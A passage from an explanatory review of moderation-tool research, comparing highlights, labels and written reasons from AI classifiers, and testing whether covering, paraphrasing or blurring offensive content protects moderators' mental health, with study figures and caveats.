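| Plain highlights | no measurable gain over a prediction alone in Carton and colleagues' test | about 2 seconds faster than a prediction alone, but little different from an unmarked comment | readers may overlook unmarked text |
| Labelled highlights | unchanged for Calabrese and colleagues' professionals; 12 points higher with Carvallo and colleagues' intent tags | 1.3 seconds saved by professionals; 6 seconds added for crowd workers | no measurable harm to professionals; not reported for crowd workers |
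| Written reasons | 4.7 points higher with Zhang and colleagues' expert text; no gain with machine text | about 4 seconds added | 16 points lower on the Alabama joke; ratings follow whichever verdict the text defends |

The accuracy figures can't be ranked because the posts, participants and standards for a correct answer differed. The gains also came from crowd workers, who had more to learn than professionals. Experts may also be harder to sway. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) found that a language model's suggestions shifted crowd workers' answers towards its own labels in subjective tasks, but did not establish whether experts would be less influenced.

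The difference in harm is probably real, because a reviewer can check a label more easily than a written reason. If "are parasites" is tagged "dehumanising comparison", the reviewer can check the tag against the words in the post. A sentence about what the post implies may depend on a stereotype or event the reviewer has never heard of, so the reviewer has to accept or reject it without being able to check it.

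This suggests using labels routinely and written reasons sparingly. Zhang and colleagues propose showing explanations only on hard posts. If one post in ten came with a written reason that took four seconds to read, it would add an average of 0.4 seconds per post, less than the 1.3 seconds that labels saved at Snapchat. Good candidates for written reasons are posts that a classifier flags but in which a tagging model finds no passage to label, since their meaning may depend on something outside the text. A language model is also most likely to get the implication of these posts wrong, so the screen should include the best argument against the flag.

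## Can marking or hiding words protect reviewers?

A program that selects words to highlight can also select words to hide. For "You people are a plague on this town", the screen could colour "plague" yellow, cover it with a grey bar, or replace it with a milder word such as "nuisance". Highlighting draws attention to the worst word, so someone who reads hundreds of such comments a day might well prefer to have it covered, provided they could still judge the comment correctly.

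### What the work does to people

In *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*, Spence and DeMarco (2025) surveyed 160 of the roughly 200 moderators at an international company. Almost a quarter reported moderate to severe psychological distress, and a third had scores associated with clinical depression. More than three quarters had seen hate speech at work. Moderators who saw upsetting material every day scored about 4.5 points higher on a distress scale from 0 to 40 than those who saw it weekly or monthly.

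The survey can't show that the material caused the distress, since people already in distress may find more of what they see upsetting. It included moderators who see images of abuse, so the figures would probably differ for people who review only text. EU-OSHA, the EU's workplace safety agency, also lists sleep disorders, emotional exhaustion and desensitisation among the risks of the job.

Moderators also blame quotas and constant accuracy checks for their stress. A tool that spares them from reading some words but slows them down could therefore replace one source of stress with another.

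### HateBuffer

In *HateBuffer*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested covers and milder wording on hate speech. They asked 80 Korean speakers, 11 of whom had moderated an online community, to act as moderators for a fictional news site. Everyone judged the same 100 comments, half of them hateful, rating how hateful each one was and choosing whether to delete it.

One comment blamed women for Korea's "downfall". Four groups of 20 saw it in different forms:

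- The control group saw the original, with "women" highlighted in grey and "downfall" underlined.
- The anonymising group saw a grey bar in place of "women".
- The paraphrasing group saw "embarrassing moment" in place of "downfall".
- The revealing group saw both changes and could click on either to see the original words.

Harmless comments had words marked, covered or reworded in similar ways, so reviewers could not tell from the formatting which comments were hateful. The control group saw highlights and no group saw plain comments, so the experiment compares marking words with hiding them.

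Participants rated six positive and six negative feelings before and after the task. Their ratings gave a balance between −24 and 24. They also answered questions about fatigue, with higher scores meaning more fatigue.

| Group | Severity of hateful comments, 1 to 5 | Balance of feelings, before and after | Fatigue, before and after | Accuracy | Hateful comments deleted | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
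| Control | 3.94 | 12.00, 1.95 | 2.60, 9.05 | 79% | 62% | 18.1 |
| Anonymising | 3.56 | 10.65, 2.70 | 2.25, 6.20 | 75% | 54% | 18.1 |
| Paraphrasing | 3.66 | 10.35, 0.20 | 2.80, 8.35 | 80% | 67% | 26.1 |
| Revealing | 3.58 | 10.35, −0.30 | 3.75, 10.50 | 79% | 71% | 25.2 |

All three experimental groups rated the hateful comments as less severe than the control group did, which is unsurprising because people who read milder words tend to give milder ratings. But mood fell and fatigue rose in every group, with no significant differences between groups at the end.

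With 20 people per group, the experiment had a good chance of detecting only differences in mood of about six points or more, which is over half of the control group's fall. It could easily have missed a smaller benefit. However, the two groups that read paraphrases ended up in a slightly worse mood than the control group, so there is no sign of a benefit from milder wording.

Accuracy held up, and the revealing group deleted 71% of the hateful comments, compared with 62% for the control group. This difference could be due to chance. If it is real, it probably had a cost. Half the comments were harmless, so

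share of harmless comments kept = 2 × accuracy − share of hateful comments deleted

This gives about 96% for the control group and 87% for the revealing group. The revealing group caught more hate but also deleted about 13% of the harmless comments, compared with 4% in the control group. Its participants may simply have been more willing to delete comments. One woman in the paraphrasing group said she often deleted a comment because she imagined the worst version of it.

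Participants' opinions of the tool were more favourable than the measurements. Three quarters of the paraphrasing group agreed that the milder wording protected their well-being, and 45% of the anonymising group agreed that the covers did. The revealing group was less convinced that being able to see the original protected them, but most found it useful for making decisions.

In interviews, one participant said having to click gave her time to prepare for what she was about to read. Others worried about absorbing the commenters' opinions. For a woman in the control group, reading complaints about some baseball players had made her begin to wonder whether they really had done something wrong. A woman in the anonymising group thought hiding the name of a country kept her from starting to dislike it. Park and colleagues did not measure whether anyone's attitudes changed, so this kind of protection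 remains untested.

### Why people may feel protected when they are not

Park and colleagues suggest that the paraphrases may have cancelled out their benefit by slowing people down. The group that read paraphrases spent 15.7 seconds on each comment, compared with 10.8 seconds for the control group, so they saw milder material but for longer. They also had to guess what the writer had really said, which takes effort. The task was short, so a benefit might appear only over a full working day.

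The anonymising group offers a rough check on the first explanation, because its members worked as fast as the control group. Their mood fell by 8.0 points, compared with 10.1 in the control group, and their fatigue rose by 4.0 points, compared with 6.5. These results fit the idea that covers help a little and extra reading time cancels the help, but such small differences could be due to chance. The last explanation could also work in the other direction, because a full day of guessing at hidden words might tire people more than it protects them.

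Research on disturbing images gives some support to the idea that people fill in what they can't see. In *Evaluating image modification as a harm reduction approach in content moderation*, 309 crowd workers judged images that were blurred, grey or unaltered. Neither change reduced the workers' anxiety, negative mood or unwanted memories of the images. People who saw blurred images said they tried hard to imagine the missing details.

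In a second experiment, 365 people could choose how to see the images. Seventy per cent chose the originals, and half of that group said they wanted to judge accurately. About half of those who chose blurring said it had softened the impact, but people who chose altered images fared no better on mood or anxiety than those who chose the originals. The comparison is imperfect because people who choose blurring may be more sensitive to begin with. Even so, a platform that relied on its moderators' opinions could easily adopt a tool that doesn't help them.

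*No evidence of protection* (2026) used a simulated moderation task to test another technique, imagining a sheet of bulletproof glass in front of the screen. The technique did not reduce psychological harm among 202 crowd workers.

### Letting the reviewer control the blur

Interactive blurring has produced better results. Dang, Riedl and Lease (2018), in *But Who Protects the Moderators?*, asked how little of an image a reviewer needs to see to judge it correctly. Das, Dang and Lease (2020), in *Fast, Accurate, and Healthier*, compared six screens. Each crowd worker judged nine images: three pornographic, three violent and three safe.

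A strong blur that workers could not remove lowered accuracy by about 27 points. When they could clear a small area by moving the mouse over it, they were as accurate and as fast as people who saw the originals. Of these workers, 18% said the job would leave them emotionally drained, compared with 40% of those who saw the originals. But when workers had to click to clear each area, 51% said this. An option to reveal the original may therefore help little if it takes too much effort, which could matter for a tool like HateBuffer.

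A slider that adjusted the blur raised positive feelings, but none of the interactive screens measurably reduced negative feelings. Participants had looked at nine images, so their answers about exhaustion were guesses about how they would feel if they did this all day.

Blurring the whole image can also remove what a reviewer needs. In *Mitigating Viewer Impact from Disturbing Imagery using AI Filters* (2023), full blurring reduced negative feelings by about 26% but made the images much harder to interpret. Participants were more willing to use a filter that blurred only part of the image. Das and colleagues also describe an earlier test with Google's own moderators, who felt more positive when they saw images in grey but found blurred images irritating.

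These results may not apply to text. A reviewer can often recognise a body through a blur and decide without seeing the wound. A covered word has no visible outline, so the reviewer has to work it out from the rest of the sentence or uncover it.

### Do highlights make the reading worse?

*Towards Conceptualization of "Fair Explanation"* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2023) found that highlights upset people less, even though they point to the most offensive words. The researchers showed 283 crowd workers 12 tweets that a classifier had flagged as hatred of Asian people during the COVID-19 pandemic. Half of the flags were wrong. One group saw only the tweets, and another also saw which words LIME had picked out. A third saw a version of each tweet that the researchers had edited by hand so that the classifier no longer flagged it, with the changed words highlighted.

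Participants rated six negative feelings before and after the task, on a scale spanning 24 points. The total rose by 3.42 points for people who saw only the tweets and by 1.70 points for those who saw LIME's highlights. A difference this large would arise by chance about 3% of the time if highlights had no effect. But the researchers compared three screens on five measures, making 15 comparisons. If these were independent, there would be about an even chance of at least one false positive at the usual 5% threshold, so the result needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

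Nguyen and colleagues think highlights may let people look at a few words without taking in the whole tweet. If so, the relief comes from reading less, and reading less is probably also why highlights made people underestimate toxicity in the experiment by Carton and colleagues.

Accuracy was also poor. People who saw LIME's highlights were right 47.6% of the time, and those who saw the edited tweets were right 46.5% of the time, on a set where half of the tweets were hateful. The researchers chose tweets that the classifier was least sure about, which partly explains the low figures. They report the difference as statistically significant, but the averages are too close for that, so at least one of the printed numbers is probably wrong.

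Participants also rated their workload by answering questions about effort, frustration and time pressure. The researchers report no significant difference in these ratings between the three screens. Both kinds of explanation made the task take longer, so the study found no evidence that highlights lightened the work.

Among people who saw the edited tweets, negative feelings rose by 4.11 points for Asian participants and 1.74 for everyone else. The other two screens showed no significant gap between these groups. An average over all reviewers can therefore hide added distress among the people the posts attack. One of Park and colleagues' participants said that comments about her own gender would hurt less if the screen hid the target.

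### When the program hides the wrong word

In the HateBuffer experiment, people had already labelled the targets and offensive expressions by hand, and two of the researchers picked the best three of ten rewordings that GPT-4o produced for each comment. A platform would need a program to find the words and choose the rewordings, and the experiment does not show what happens when that program makes mistakes.

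The program can miss offensive words. If it finds each one 80% of the time, and its misses are independent, it will cover all the offensive words in a comment with three of them only about half the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51). In the other cases, the reviewer will see a slur that should have been hidden. The program also won't cover hateful text that contains no offensive words, and a reviewer who is used to treating uncovered text as mild may not read it carefully.

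Attribution scores are a poor guide to which words will hurt reviewers. With leave-one-out, redundant insults such as "pathetic" and "disgusting" would both stay visible. In the post about Muslim neighbours who brought soup, the program would cover "Muslim", which doesn't need hiding. The reviewer would still see that the post is harmless, but wouldn't see that the name of a group had triggered the flag.

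A more basic problem is that the reviewer's decision often depends on the same words as the classifier's. With "plague" covered, a reviewer reading "You people are a … on this town" can't tell whether the hidden word is "plague" or "blessing".

Who the target is can matter just as much. One participant in the revealing group said she would not have considered the comment about Korea's "downfall" hateful if it had blamed criminals, so she uncovered the target to check. The anonymising group could not uncover targets, and it deleted the smallest share of hateful comments, though again the difference could be due to chance. Sometimes the target's name was a slur. In the interviews, several people who had seen only altered comments wanted to delete some they had kept, often because the original contained a slur.

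A button that reveals the original helps only if reviewers use it. One participant checked every original because he felt responsible for the decision, so he still read everything the tool had hidden, only later. Another found it less stressful not to look and uncovered offensive expressions only twice. He got more protection, but he may have missed words that mattered to some of his decisions.

A cover could instead describe what it hides, for example "[slur for an ethnic group]" or "[comparison to a disease]". This would use the same kind of tag as a labelled highlight and keep most of the information reviewers need to decide. Park and colleagues did not test such covers, and a wrong description could mislead a reviewer more than a blank bar would. The platform could also require reviewers to see the original before deciding to keep a flagged post, since covering a slur can make a hateful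 comment look acceptable.

Altered text also complicates appeals. Park and colleagues point out that users will defend the words they wrote, while the reviewer may have judged a different version. If the platform trains its classifier on that decision, it will use the decision as a label for the original post. The platform should record which version the reviewer saw, because a reviewer who keeps a comment about an "embarrassing moment" might have deleted one about a "downfall".
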